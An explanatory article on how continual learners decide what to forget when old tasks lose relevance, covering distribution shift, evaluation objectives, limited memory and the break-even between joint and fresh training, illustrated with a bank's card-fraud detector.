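# How a continual learner decides what to forget when old tasks lose relevance

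## What it means for an old task to lose relevance

A continual learner is a machine-learning model that keeps training on a stream of data instead of training once on a fixed set. Ordinary machine learning assumes that all data, in training and in later use, come from one unchanging distribution, but continual learning does not. In this field, a task is a stretch of the stream during which the distribution stays roughly the same, and a distribution shift is a change over time in the inputs, the correct answers to them, or both.

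A bank's card-fraud detector is a learner of this kind. The model labels each payment fraudulent or legitimate, and the bank usually finds out later which it was. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), which examines Belgian card payments from the spring of 2015, such data keep shifting because cardholders change how they shop and fraudsters change their methods.

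The two obvious ways to keep the detector current are to train it further on the new payments alone or to retrain it from scratch on everything the bank has recorded. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of both. Training on new data alone tends to make the model worse at what it learned before. Full retraining, then the usual practice in industry, takes a great deal of computation, and some large models of the time needed more than 10,000 days of graphics-processor time. Most research on continual learning looks for methods between these two, and for decades most of it assumed that everything old was worth keeping.

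### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A neural network keeps all it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its weights. At each training step the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the error on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way. If the batch contains no old examples, nothing holds the old answers in place. To a first approximation, one step of size η changes the error on an old example by

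−η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old is the gradient of the error on the old example and g_new the gradient on the new batch. When the two point in similar directions, the product is positive and the old error falls along with the new one. When they oppose each other, each step that helps with the new data makes the old answer worse.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this in large language models by training a model on questions it had answered incorrectly, then rechecking the ones it had answered correctly. The model learned the new answers but forgot some of the old ones. Among the old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new questions, most of the forgotten ones were in the third with the strongest opposition.

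Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of still-useful old knowledge as a side effect of learning something new. What a model loses this way has little to do with which knowledge has lost relevance. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during training to find out where the forgetting happens. Most of it occurred in the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and specifically in those of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A one-line change to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, without harming the new learning. So a good part of the forgetting in these models came from what the new text happened to leave out.

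Some knowledge that a learner appears to have lost is still there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples restored a missing ability. A drop in accuracy at one moment therefore doesn't show whether the learner has lost the knowledge or only failed to use it.

Two basic remedies recur in this literature. A replay buffer is a store of past examples that the learner mixes into its current training, so that each batch again contains something old. An importance penalty works on the weights instead. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, dates from 2017 and adds a term to the error that training minimizes:

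error on new data + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old is its value after the earlier task, F_i is an estimate of how sensitive the old answers are to that weight, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered little to the old task can change freely, while the penalty resists changes to the others.

Both remedies increase stability, the ability to retain what the model has learned, but can reduce plasticity, the ability to learn something new. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner making exact Bayesian updates would avoid this trade-off, because such a learner can change its parameters with every observation without losing information. Networks trained by gradient descent are only approximate learners. In the paper's experiments, they trained most efficiently with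 a moderate amount of forgetting, even when the data distribution did not change.

It is less certain how badly a fraud detector would be affected. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) found little research on continual learning for fraud, with most of the field's work being on images. It also describes an early card-fraud study that compared replay and EWC with plain further training on new data. In that study, plain training seemed to cause the least forgetting.

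### Why the field counted all forgetting as failure

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and continual learning grew up as the attempt to cure it. The cure shaped the yardstick. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, give the usual objective, which is to minimize the total error over all tasks seen so far, and a standard measure of forgetting after T tasks:

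F = 1/(T−1) Σ [L(θ_T, X_t) − L(θ_t, X_t)]

If L stands for error, each term compares the error on task t's test set X_t at the end of training with the error just after the model learned that task. Every old task has the same weight, regardless of whether it will come up again or whether its answers are still true.

The problems used to test continual learners rarely included tasks that lose relevance. In one common benchmark, the learner classifies handwritten digits that are rotated to a new angle with each task, and the experimenters then test it on all the angles so far. A rotated 3 is still a 3, so the old answers stay correct. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objected that remembering everything is "neither feasible nor necessary", because in the real world a learner has to do well on future tasks. Its example was fraud detection, where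 new security measures can make a fraud technique impossible to use.

In a 2021 experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, which Verwimp and colleagues recount, a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 did worse on news from 2018 and 2019, which contained new names and words. Updating the model on the incoming articles cut its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 10% on the two new years but raised it by 5% on the earlier ones. The update made the model worse if every year counts equally, but better if the model is meant for upcoming news.

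Recent work separates two problems that the old measure combined. *Authority Before Utility* (2026), on the memory of language models, treats remembering everything and forgetting what is obsolete as separate requirements. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) considers whether each piece of an AI agent's knowledge should be active, dormant or retired. In deliberate forgetting, a learner removes, weakens or sets aside old knowledge to make fewer mistakes later. When a person or a law orders erasure, as under the European right to be forgotten, the system must remove the specified data even if they are still useful. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* points out that knowledge the system can recover does not meet this requirement.

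### Three ways the data can change

Whether an old answer is still correct after a shift depends on what shifted. Here, X is the input (the details of a payment) and Y is the right answer (fraud or not). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) separates the cases by which probabilities change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(Y|X), does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. It may do badly on the cartoons, but what it learned about photographs is still correct. The bank sees covariate shift when its customers start to shop abroad more.

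In label shift, which González and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(Y), change, while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. This also changes P(Y|X). Suppose a pattern is ten times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with that pattern has about a 1% chance of being fraud. If the rate rises to one in 100, the chance rises to about 9%. A detector that reports probabilities based on the old rate will now be wrong, even though the definition and appearance of fraud haven't changed. The bank can correct this by multiplying the detector's odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, without making the detector unlearn anything about what fraud looks like.

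Concept shift occurs when the rule from input to answer changes. The textbook's examples include diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names of soft drinks across the United States. This is the only kind of shift that makes old knowledge false, and it is also the hardest to notice. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two worlds produce the same inputs and differ only in the rule, no test on unlabelled inputs can tell them apart better than chance. The fraud detector can detect such a change only because the bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent.

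### Relevance, and the four states of an old task

The relevance of an old task is how much keeping what the learner learned on it lowers the learner's expected future error. (The natural measure of that error is average lifelong error, the error on each next observation averaged over the learner's whole life.) Written out, relevance is

R = p (e_drop − e_keep) + s

where p is the share of future observations that belong to the old task's situations, e_keep is the error on those observations if the learner keeps the old knowledge, and e_drop is the error if it drops the knowledge and has to relearn. The last term, s, is the effect on everything else. It is positive when the old knowledge helps with other tasks. It is negative when the old knowledge takes up room or causes negative transfer, meaning that it makes performance on a new task worse than it would be without it.

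Leaving s aside, the sign of R depends on whether the old task's inputs will occur again and, if so, whether the learned answers are still right. A task is live if its inputs still occur with the same right answers. It is dormant if its inputs are absent now but will return with the same right answers. It is finished if its inputs will never return, so p is zero and it no longer matters whether the learned answers are right. It is contradicted if its inputs still occur but the learned answers are wrong, in which case e_keep exceeds e_drop and keeping the task does harm. Finished and contradicted tasks are both obsolete.

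Here are four old tasks that a fraud detector might carry, one in each state.

| Old task | Will its inputs occur? | Are the answers still right? | State | What keeping it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone scam that criminals are running now | Yes, every day | Yes | Live | Capacity and training time, which it earns back |
| A fake-shop scam that comes in waves, around the big sales | Not now, but next season | Yes | Dormant | Capacity and training time all year, for a few weeks' benefit |
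| Payments with cloned magnetic stripes, after the stripe's withdrawal | No | No longer matters | Finished | Capacity and training time, for nothing |
| Online checkout at machine speed, once a sign of stolen card numbers | Yes | No: customers' AI agents now shop this way | Contradicted | Wrong answers, in the form of blocked customers |

*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) uses fraud that spikes around Black Friday each year as its example of recurring drift. In March, the task of detecting this fraud looks just like one that has ended permanently, since neither produces any data.

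The magnetic stripe is still in use, although the table treats it as finished. *Swiping left on magnetic stripes* (Hyman, 2026) gives Mastercard's timetable for removing it. The stripe became optional on new cards in most markets from 2024, no new credit or debit card will have one by 2029 (prepaid cards in the United States and Canada are exempt for now), and it will be gone from all Mastercard credit and debit cards by 2033. Mastercard is the first network to do this, so a bank that also issues other networks' cards may see swipes for longer. Until swipes stop, detecting stripe fraud remains a relevant task, though a shrinking one, and a detector that forgot it early would miss fraud that still occurs.

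Machine-speed checkout is also a real case. In *From bot to buyer*, Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, writes that purchases by AI agents often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems exist to block. Mistakenly blocking legitimate agents is one of the problems Visa wants to solve with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets agents identify themselves to shops. Visa is promoting its own remedy, but the mechanism is plausible. Forestell also reports a 25% rise in transactions by malicious bots over six months, so the old rule is now wrong for some machine-speed purchases but still right for others. The detector has to revise the rule without discarding it.

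These states can also change. A scam can come back after a year with its signs reversed, so a task that seemed dormant turns out to be contradicted. A rule can also lapse and then come back into force. Lamaakal and colleagues tested such a sequence, and plain retraining lost the most accuracy when the first rule returned.

### What it costs to keep an obsolete task

A finished task can keep using memory and training time. The learners in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trained at each step on 16 new examples and 16 from a replay buffer of past examples. They filled the buffer by reservoir insertion, which gives every past example the same chance of a place. A task that made up 30% of the history therefore takes up about 30% of a full buffer and 15% of the examples in each training step, whether or not it will ever return.

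The same work tested what a learner loses by forgetting finished tasks. Its tasks used handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and labels. Every second task used the same scramble, and each of the others used a new one that never returned. A learner with room for 1,000 past examples soon forgot the scrambles that never returned, but it did about as well on incoming data as a learner with room for a million. The scrambling left the tasks with almost nothing in common, which keeps s close to zero by design. Real kinds of fraud have more in common, so a detector might still use what it learned from cloned stripes to spot other counterfeits.

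A contradicted task causes wrong answers from the first day, and the usual protections against forgetting make this worse. Lamaakal and colleagues changed the definitions of some image categories, left others alone, and gave each method four newly labelled examples per changed category. Plain retraining of the whole model kept 13.6% of the obsolete decisions. Replay kept 21.9%, EWC 27.1%, and learning without forgetting, which trains the updated model to imitate the old one's outputs, 24.6%. These three protective methods did better on the unchanged categories, scoring between 91.0% and 92.4%, while plain retraining scored 80.1%. The paper's own method, which also received a written description of what had changed, kept 7.9% of the obsolete decisions and scored 93.4% on the unchanged categories.

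## Choosing what the learner is judged on

Whether a learner should forget an old task depends on how we score the learner. Suppose a bank is choosing between fraud detector A, which has kept everything it learned, and detector B, which has forgotten how to detect cloned-stripe fraud and reversed its old rule about machine-speed checkout. The bank has a stored test set for each old task, with labels that were correct at the time. For simplicity, assume that every label in the checkout test set is now wrong, so a detector that scores 10% on the stored labels classifies 90% of such payments correctly today.

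| Old task | A on the stored tests | B on the stored tests | Share of next month's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current phone scam | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Fake shops around the sales | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Cloned magnetic stripes | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Machine-speed checkout | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A averages 90% on the four stored tests and B averages 61%, but on next month's payments A will be right 82% of the time and B about 95%. B has forgotten far too much if we judge by the stored tests, while A has forgotten too little if we judge by next month's payments. Most research on continual learning uses a version of the stored-test average.

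### Accuracy on every past task

After T tasks, average accuracy is

Acc = (1/T) Σ a_T,j

where a_T,j is the learner's accuracy on task j's test set once it has trained on all T tasks. This is the field's usual objective, turned into a score. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of one family of methods, adopts it, and *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) calls the equivalent average error standard practice.

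Some researchers also score the learner during training. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, reports averaged anytime accuracy. After each task, it computes the average accuracy over all tasks so far, and at the end it averages those values. This gives the oldest tasks the most weight. In a run of ten tasks, the first task enters all ten averages and accounts for 29% of the weight in the final score, while the tenth accounts for 1%.

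To see what average accuracy assumes about the future, compare it with what a learner would ideally minimize, which is its expected error on the next observation:

Σ q_j L_j(θ)

Here L_j(θ) is the error on task j of a learner with weights θ, and q_j is the probability that the next observation comes from that task. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. Average accuracy replaces every q_j with 1/T. That would be correct if the next payment were equally likely to come from any past task, with the same right answers as before, and could not come from a new one.

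Joint training, or training on all tasks seen so far, replaces q_j with the task's share of the history. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that most methods against forgetting approximate joint training. These methods therefore share its usually unstated assumption that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. The assumption is reasonable when a learner gradually explores more of a stable world. For example, a delivery robot that learns its way around one building after another will probably return to all of them. It fails when the world changes irreversibly, as when card networks withdraw the magnetic stripe.

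Fresh training restarts the learner at each new task and trains it on that task alone. It rests on the opposite assumption, that nothing in the past is a reliable guide.

### Average lifelong error

The main alternative comes from *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Saurabh Kumar and colleagues. It scores the learner on each new observation as it arrives. For a life of N observations, the average lifelong error is

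ALE = (1/N) Σ E[ℓ(θ_n, o_n+1)], subject to a limit on computation

where θ_n stands for the learner's weights after n observations, o_n+1 is the next observation, ℓ is the error on it, and E averages over chance. The learner has to predict first and may train on the answer only afterwards. A task that takes up 30% of the learner's life makes up 30% of the score, but only through the errors the learner makes while the task is running. If a task has ended for good, how well the learner would still do on it has no effect.

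The limit on computation matters as much as the average. With unlimited computation and memory, a learner could retrain its whole network on the entire history after every payment. It could keep the old checkout rule and know that the rule had lapsed while adapting to new fraud, so it would have no reason to forget anything. A learner with limited resources has to give something up. Kumar and colleagues leave the form of the limit open because the bottleneck may be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors, depending on the technology available.

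They draw three conclusions from this objective. Remembering a past task is useful only if it improves later decisions. Forgetting a task that will return may do little harm if the learner can relearn it quickly. A learner also benefits from predicting change. If it can tell that fake-shop scams come back with the sales while stripe payments are dying out, it can divide its memory accordingly.

The original objective averages performance over an infinite lifetime, so a learner that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as one that doesn't, because no finite period affects an infinite average. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this seldom matters in a changing world, where a slow learner does badly again after every change. A bank could avoid the issue by averaging over a fixed period, such as the coming year.

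A more practical difficulty is that nobody can compute the average lifelong error in advance. The bank can compute today's average accuracy from its stored tests, but it won't know next year's errors until they happen, so it has to decide what to forget based on a forecast.

### When forgetting was harmless and when it helped

In 2023 Kumar and colleagues tested how much forgetting hurts performance under this objective. They used the scrambled digits described earlier, in which every second task is the same recurring scramble. They made two separate sets of 100 scrambles, with 400 images per scramble, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They chose the learning rate using a sequence of tasks from the first set, then scored the learners by their average accuracy on incoming images across three sequences from the second.

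In the first comparison, a task lasted 2,000 steps, long enough for the learner to see each image 80 times and reach 100% accuracy. The learner with room for 1,000 past examples forgot the one-off scrambles but still did about as well as the one with room for a million. This was partly because the small buffer held a random sample of the history, so about 500 of its places went to the recurring scramble. By the end of the run, each of the others had about five. Random sampling worked here because the task that had filled most of the history was also the one that kept returning. A scam that appears for one week a year would get few places in such a buffer, even if it was certain to return.

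The second comparison was harsher. One learner erased everything at the end of each task, resetting its network to random weights and emptying its million-example buffer. It therefore forgot the recurring scramble as well, and had to relearn it every time. With tasks of 2,000 steps, it scored worse than the same learner without resets. With tasks of 20,000 steps it scored only slightly worse, because relearning took up a small part of each task. (Lanzillota and colleagues derive a break-even task length, beyond which starting afresh can beat joint training.)

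Forgetting had at best done no harm until the researchers shrank the network. They kept the tasks at 20,000 steps and cut the hidden layers from 1,000 units wide to 100, 25 and finally 10. As the network got smaller, the learner that erased everything began to outperform the one that erased nothing. At a width of 10, the learner that erased nothing got worse as the run went on, because it had too little capacity to both remember everything and keep learning.

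The relevance of a task is R = p (e_drop − e_keep) + s. A finished scramble has p = 0, so its relevance is just s, its effect on everything else. In the large network, s was close to zero, so keeping the old knowledge made little difference. In the smallest network, s was negative because keeping old knowledge interfered with new learning.

The third result is weaker evidence for deliberate forgetting than it first appears. A reset discards old knowledge, but it also gives the network fresh weights, which are a known remedy for networks that have lost the ability to learn. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The resets also came exactly when the task changed, whereas a real fraud detector would first have to detect the change. But each reset also erased what the network had learned about the recurring scramble, along with what it had learned about the finished ones. A learner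 that forgot only the finished ones might have done better still, but Kumar and colleagues did not test one.

### A learner with one bit of memory

Forgetting can be necessary even if the world never changes. Kumar and colleagues show this with a learner that predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Each bit differs from the one before it with probability p, which is unknown but fixed, so the learner has only p to learn.

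Suppose that p, the probability that the bit flips, is 0.8 in nine worlds out of ten and 0.2 in the tenth. A learner with ample memory counts how often the bit flips and soon learns which value p has. It then always predicts a flip if p is 0.8 and a repeat if p is 0.2, so it is right 80% of the time in either case.

A learner with exactly one bit of memory can record either which kind of world it is in or the last observation, but not both. If it records the kind of world, it may know that the next observation will probably differ from the last, but it won't remember what the last one was, so its predictions will be right half the time. Because the common worlds are so much more likely than the rare one, it does better to store the last observation and always predict the opposite. It is then right 80% of the time in the common worlds and 20% in the rare one, an average of 74%.

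The learner overwrites its memory at every step and never collects evidence about p. On average, it stays six points behind the unlimited learner, however long it runs. Judged on retention, it forgets everything it sees, but it makes good use of the memory it has.

The same thing can happen in larger systems. In another example from the same work, electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons, and the patterns never change. A network with room for both will eventually learn them and stop changing, but one with room for only one pattern should relearn it each season. A fraud detector should also keep relearning if a fixed set of scams, all certain to return, were too large for its network.

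### Dividing a limited memory

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, work out how a learner should divide limited memory among several things it could remember. Their learner tracks hidden quantities that drift at random, and it sees only noisy measurements of them. The limit applies to the information that its memory state S carries about the history H of measurements:

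I(S; H) ≤ B

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the history. For a single quantity, the lowest possible long-run squared error is

M + D e^(−2B)

where M is the error that would remain with unlimited memory and D is the additional error of a learner with no memory at all. D is thus the error that memory can remove. The formula measures B in natural units. In ordinary bits, each extra bit cuts the removable error to a quarter of what it was.

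With several independent quantities, the learner has to choose amounts of memory B_i that add up to B and minimize Σ D_i e^(−2B_i). The solution is to put each small addition of memory where it removes the most error:

B_i = ½ log(D_i / w) if D_i is greater than w, and otherwise B_i = 0

The cutoff w falls as the total memory grows. Suppose three quantities have removable errors of 16, 4 and 1. A learner with one bit of memory should use it on the first. With three bits, it should use two on the first and one on the second. The third gets nothing until the total exceeds three bits. So a learner may be right to retain nothing about something it could have learned, even if one with more memory in the same world may be right to retain it.

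How long information stays useful also affects its share of memory. One of the paper's examples has 300 quantities, of which a hundred keep 99% of their value from one step to the next, a hundred keep 95% and a hundred keep 90%. By the formula, the hundred that change fastest should get no memory until the other two hundred have about 220 bits between them. Wen and colleagues also looked at pairs of quantities in which one influences the other. Such a pair received more than twice the memory of a single quantity, and the ratio was higher when memory was scarcer. Information that helps with two predictions is worth more than information that helps with one, which is the effect that a positive s measures.

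These results are exact for a simple setting in which the equations are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the learner knows from the start how every quantity behaves. The learner never has to find out whether something has lost relevance, which is the hard part for a fraud detector. Outside this setting, the case for keeping a piece of knowledge still depends on how much error it removes and on what else could use the same memory.

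### Weighting old tasks by what is at stake

Average lifelong error, in its plain form, counts every mistake equally and ignores anything that doesn't occur in the stream. Lanzillota and colleagues favour it for measuring performance, but note that fairness, robustness, coverage or worst-case performance may call for other ways of retaining knowledge. They also accept retention as the proper standard where memory matters more than real-time performance.

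The bank has several such reasons to retain old knowledge. It can write most of them into the objective as weights:

J = (1/N) Σ [c_n+1 ℓ(θ_n, o_n+1) + Σ v_k L_k(θ_n)]

The first weight, c_n+1, is the cost of an error on the next payment. The second, v_k, is the value the bank places on the learner's ability at old task k, whether or not the task occurs. L_k is the error on a reference test for that task. If c is always 1 and every v_k is zero, J is the average lifelong error. If c is zero and every v_k is 1/T, J is the average error over all past tasks. These are the two main objectives, and most real needs fall somewhere between them.

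c should account for fraud that is rare but expensive. Suppose the detector can keep only some of its old knowledge, and keeping either of the two tasks below would cause 300 extra errors a year elsewhere, at $100 each.

| | Subscription scam | Takeover of a company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided in a year by keeping the task | 500 | 10 |
| Cost of each of those errors | $40 | $250,000 |
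| Effect on the number of errors | 200 fewer | 290 more |
| Effect on losses | $10,000 more | $2.47 million less |

A detector should keep the subscription scam and forget the company takeover if it is judged on its number of errors, but do the reverse if it is judged on money. The theory of limited memory leads to the same conclusion, because Wen and colleagues show that weighting the errors leaves the mathematics unchanged. For independent quantities, each D_i is multiplied by its weight. In the example with removable errors of 16, 4 and 1, suppose that mistakes about the third quantity matter 16 times as much as mistakes about the others. Its share of the three bits then rises from zero to one and a third, the same as the first quantity's, and the second gets the remaining third of a bit.

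Small groups of customers need protection for a similar reason. Suppose that 0.2% of customers use screen readers and move through a checkout page much as a bot does. If the detector forgets what it learned about them, its error rate on their payments might rise from 2% to 20%. The overall error rate would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points, which almost any gain elsewhere would outweigh. The bank can give errors on this group a larger c, or it can cap the group's error rate and raise the weight until the detector stays below the cap. Setting a requirement for the worst-served group takes more work, because the weights have to change whenever a different group becomes the worst served.

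A promise belongs in v. If the bank has agreed to screen stripe payments for a partner whose customers still swipe, the detector has to retain that ability even after the last swipe in the bank's own stream. For an old task with weights c and v, relevance becomes

R = p c (e_drop − e_keep) + v (L_drop − L_keep) + s

where L_drop and L_keep are the errors on the reference test without and with the old knowledge, and s is now in the same units as the rest. With p = 0 the first term vanishes, but a large enough v makes the task worth keeping anyway. When the agreement ends, the bank can set v to zero.

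The reference tests must use answers that are currently correct. If the bank gave the machine-speed checkout task a high v and kept its original labels, it would be rewarding the detector for blocking legitimate customers. A benchmark made of old labels likewise rewards outdated answers.

Audit is the only need in this group that weights serve badly. An auditor who asks why the bank blocked a payment two years ago needs the model that made the decision, including any rules that have since become wrong. Putting weight on the old task would make the current detector behave more like the old one without reproducing the decision. If the bank stores a frozen copy of the old model with its data, the auditor can examine that copy and the current detector can forget the old task.

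## Weighing the cost of keeping old knowledge against the cost of relearning

Keeping old knowledge can make a learner worse at the current task for as long as that task lasts. A fraud detector that trains on every past kind of fraud has to fit them all with one set of weights, so it may remain slightly worse at detecting the current kind than one trained only on that kind. If the detector forgets what it learned before, it makes mistakes at the start of each task that its old knowledge would have prevented. Because these mistakes come early, keeping old knowledge becomes less worthwhile the longer each task lasts.

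Lanzillotta and colleagues quantified the trade-off between keeping old knowledge and relearning it in July 2026. They compare the average lifelong error of joint training and fresh training, and derive the task length at which the two perform equally well.

### How the two learners work

The joint learner draws its training data from all tasks so far, in proportion to how long each one lasted. If a fraud detector has been through four equally long waves of fraud and a fifth of the same length begins, on average 20% of its training data during that wave will come from the new wave. The joint learner also starts each task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one.

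The fresh learner starts from random weights and trains only on the current task. Both learners take the same number of training steps, and the theory assumes that they have access to the exact start time of each task.

A bank would seldom keep everything a model has learned or discard all of it. Lanzillotta and her co-authors compared these extremes by completely resetting the fresh learner, so that any difference between the two learners would reflect the value of everything learned before.

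### Splitting the difference into two costs

Transfer efficiency is how much joint training lowers the average error over a task:

TE = E_fresh − E_joint

If TE is positive, the learner does better by keeping the past. If it is negative, the learner does better by starting afresh.

A learner's error on a new task usually starts high, falls, and then levels off. The level it approaches is its converged error, L∞. Instability is the difference between the two learners' converged errors on the current task:

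I = L∞_joint − L∞_fresh

Instability is the extra error that remains under joint training, compared with fresh training, however long the task lasts. If joint training levels off at 7% errors and fresh training at 5%, instability is 0.02, even if neither error rate fluctuates.

Transient error is the average amount by which a learner's error exceeds its converged error during the N steps of the task:

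δ = (1/N) Σ (L_n − L∞)

Here L_n is the error at step n. For a fresh learner, this is the error it makes while learning from scratch. A joint learner also has a transient error because it has to adjust to each new task, but it usually starts much closer to where it will end up.

By these definitions, a learner's average error over a task is L∞ + δ. Subtracting the joint learner's average from the fresh learner's gives

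TE = −I + (δ_fresh − δ_joint)

This is exact if both learners converge. Joint training is worthwhile only if it reduces error during learning by at least as much as the lasting error it adds.

### The break-even task length

Suppose that the detector scores one payment per training step. Its cumulative transient error, Δ = Nδ, is then the number of extra mistakes it makes while it learns the task. Writing the decomposition with Δ brings out the role of task length:

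TE = −I + (Δ_fresh − Δ_joint) / N

Once both learners have more or less finished learning, Δ stops growing much, so its effect on the average shrinks as the task gets longer. Instability doesn't shrink. If it is positive, the two sides balance at the critical task duration:

N* = (Δ_fresh − Δ_joint) / I

In an invented example, a fresh detector makes 300 extra mistakes while it learns a new kind of fraud, and a joint detector makes 60. After that, the joint detector makes two more mistakes per 100 payments than the fresh one, so instability is 0.02. The break-even length is (300 − 60) / 0.02 = 12,000 steps.

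| Length of the task | Extra mistakes, fresh | Extra mistakes, joint | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 steps | 300 | 60 + 60 = 120 | +0.06 |
| 12,000 steps | 300 | 60 + 240 = 300 | 0 |
| 24,000 steps | 300 | 60 + 480 = 540 | −0.01 |

The bank should keep the old knowledge if a scam ends after 3,000 payments, but it would do better to start afresh if the scam lasts for 24,000. If instability were half as large, the scam length at which the two options break even would double.

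The general result requires Δ to grow more slowly than N, which is true of any learner whose error keeps approaching its converged level. For example, if the excess error after n steps is proportional to 1/n, Δ grows only as the logarithm of N. If Δ is still growing, N appears on both sides of the equation, so there may be more than one crossing, in which case the formula gives the last one. If instability is zero or negative, the argument gives no length at which joint training must start to lose.

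The most obvious compromise is to keep the old weights but train only on current data. According to the theory, this learner converges to the same error as the fresh learner because both minimize the same objective, and only its transient error differs. Suppose the old weights cut its extra mistakes from 300 to 100. It would then overtake the joint detector after (100 − 60) / 0.02 = 2,000 steps instead of 12,000. So if old weights are useful, they strengthen the case for dropping old data.

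Old weights can also make a new task harder to learn. In *Reset & Distill* (2024), robot-control learners that simply continued training from earlier tasks did much worse on a pushing task. *Reset & Distill* argues that how well a learner learns a task may depend on the task before it. A learner that never recovers from a bad start violates the assumption that its converged error doesn't depend on its starting point.

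### Why joint training can stay worse

In a simple example, a learner has a single weight θ, and its error on a task is ½(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value for that task. The best value was 0 for nine equally long tasks and is 1 for the tenth. The joint learner minimizes average error over all ten tasks, so it settles at 0.1, and its error on the tenth is ½ × 0.9² = 0.405. The fresh learner settles at 1 and has no error on the tenth. More training won't help the joint learner, because 0.1 already gives the lowest average error.

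When every task's error has this quadratic shape, Lanzillotta and colleagues show that instability has two parts:

I = [L_k(θ_joint) − L_k(θ_k)] + (η / 4B) V

The bracket measures how much compromise hurts task k, as in the example, by comparing the task's error at the best joint solution, θ_joint, with its error at its own best solution, θ_k. The remaining term comes from noise, because a random mixture of tasks makes each training step less predictable. V measures how strongly the tasks pull the weights in different directions. A larger learning rate η increases this noise, while a larger batch size B averages more of it out.

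A real network has more capacity than a single weight. If its inputs show which task is current, it may be able to give each task its own answers with very little compromise. This fits the scrambled-digit experiments of Kumar and colleagues, in which keeping everything did little harm to a wide network but clearly harmed a very narrow one.

Joint training can do worse than training a fresh learner even when the tasks don't require a compromise. Lanzillotta and colleagues simulated tasks that depend on entirely separate sets of weights, so learning one doesn't interfere with another. Instability was zero, but the joint learner still did worse when each task's solution lay far from where the learner started. Only part of its training data came from the new task, so it learned the new weights more slowly. On the fifth of five equally long tasks, learning entirely new weights can take the joint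 learner up to five times as long as the fresh learner. A bank that adds a new kind of fraud to a long history would face this slowdown even if none of the history were wrong.

### Results on images

To test the theory on real networks, the researchers gave both learners the same image classifier, the 18-layer network ResNet-18. They tuned each learner's learning rate separately and scored the learners only on the current task. They used two sequences of tasks. The first, CLEAR, divides photographs taken between 2004 and 2014 into ten tasks by year. The photographs cover 100 categories, and their content changes gradually. The second consists of five unrelated datasets of car models, aircraft models, textures, dishes and pets, each cut down to 30 classes.

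The table gives results for both and for ten robot tasks. The scores are average accuracy for the images and average success rate for the robots, so higher is better. A positive transfer efficiency still means that joint training scored higher.

| Sequence | Length of each task | Fresh | Joint | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 steps | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| CLEAR | 6,000 steps | 0.562 | 0.713 | +0.151 |
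| CLEAR | 9,000 steps | 0.610 | 0.720 | +0.11 |
| CLEAR | 12,000 steps | 0.641 | 0.732 | +0.10 |
| Five unrelated datasets | 3,000 steps | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| Ten robot tasks | 500 rounds | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

On CLEAR, old photographs remained useful throughout. A 2006 picture of an object is still a good guide to what it looks like in 2010, so the joint learner started with a large advantage. As the tasks got longer, the fresh learner had more time to catch up, and the advantage of joint training fell by about half.

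The theory predicts no crossing here, because instability on CLEAR is close to zero. The first estimate, from tasks of 3,000 steps, was −0.066, which would mean that joint training ended up better. The estimate was negative mostly because the fresh learner had not finished learning. With 12,000 steps, it was −0.0006, with an uncertainty of the same size.

Lanzillotta and colleagues describe transfer efficiency as falling in proportion to 1/N, but the fall they measured was smaller than that. Exact 1/N scaling would have cut it from +0.216 to about +0.05 when tasks became four times as long. Their figures imply that the gap in cumulative transient error grew from about 440 to about 1,130, whereas in the invented example it is constant. One likely reason is that they lowered the learning rate gradually over each whole task, so learning also took longer on longer tasks. The gap still grew more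 slowly than N, as the theory requires, but a bank that measured its relearning cost on short tasks would underestimate the cost on long ones.

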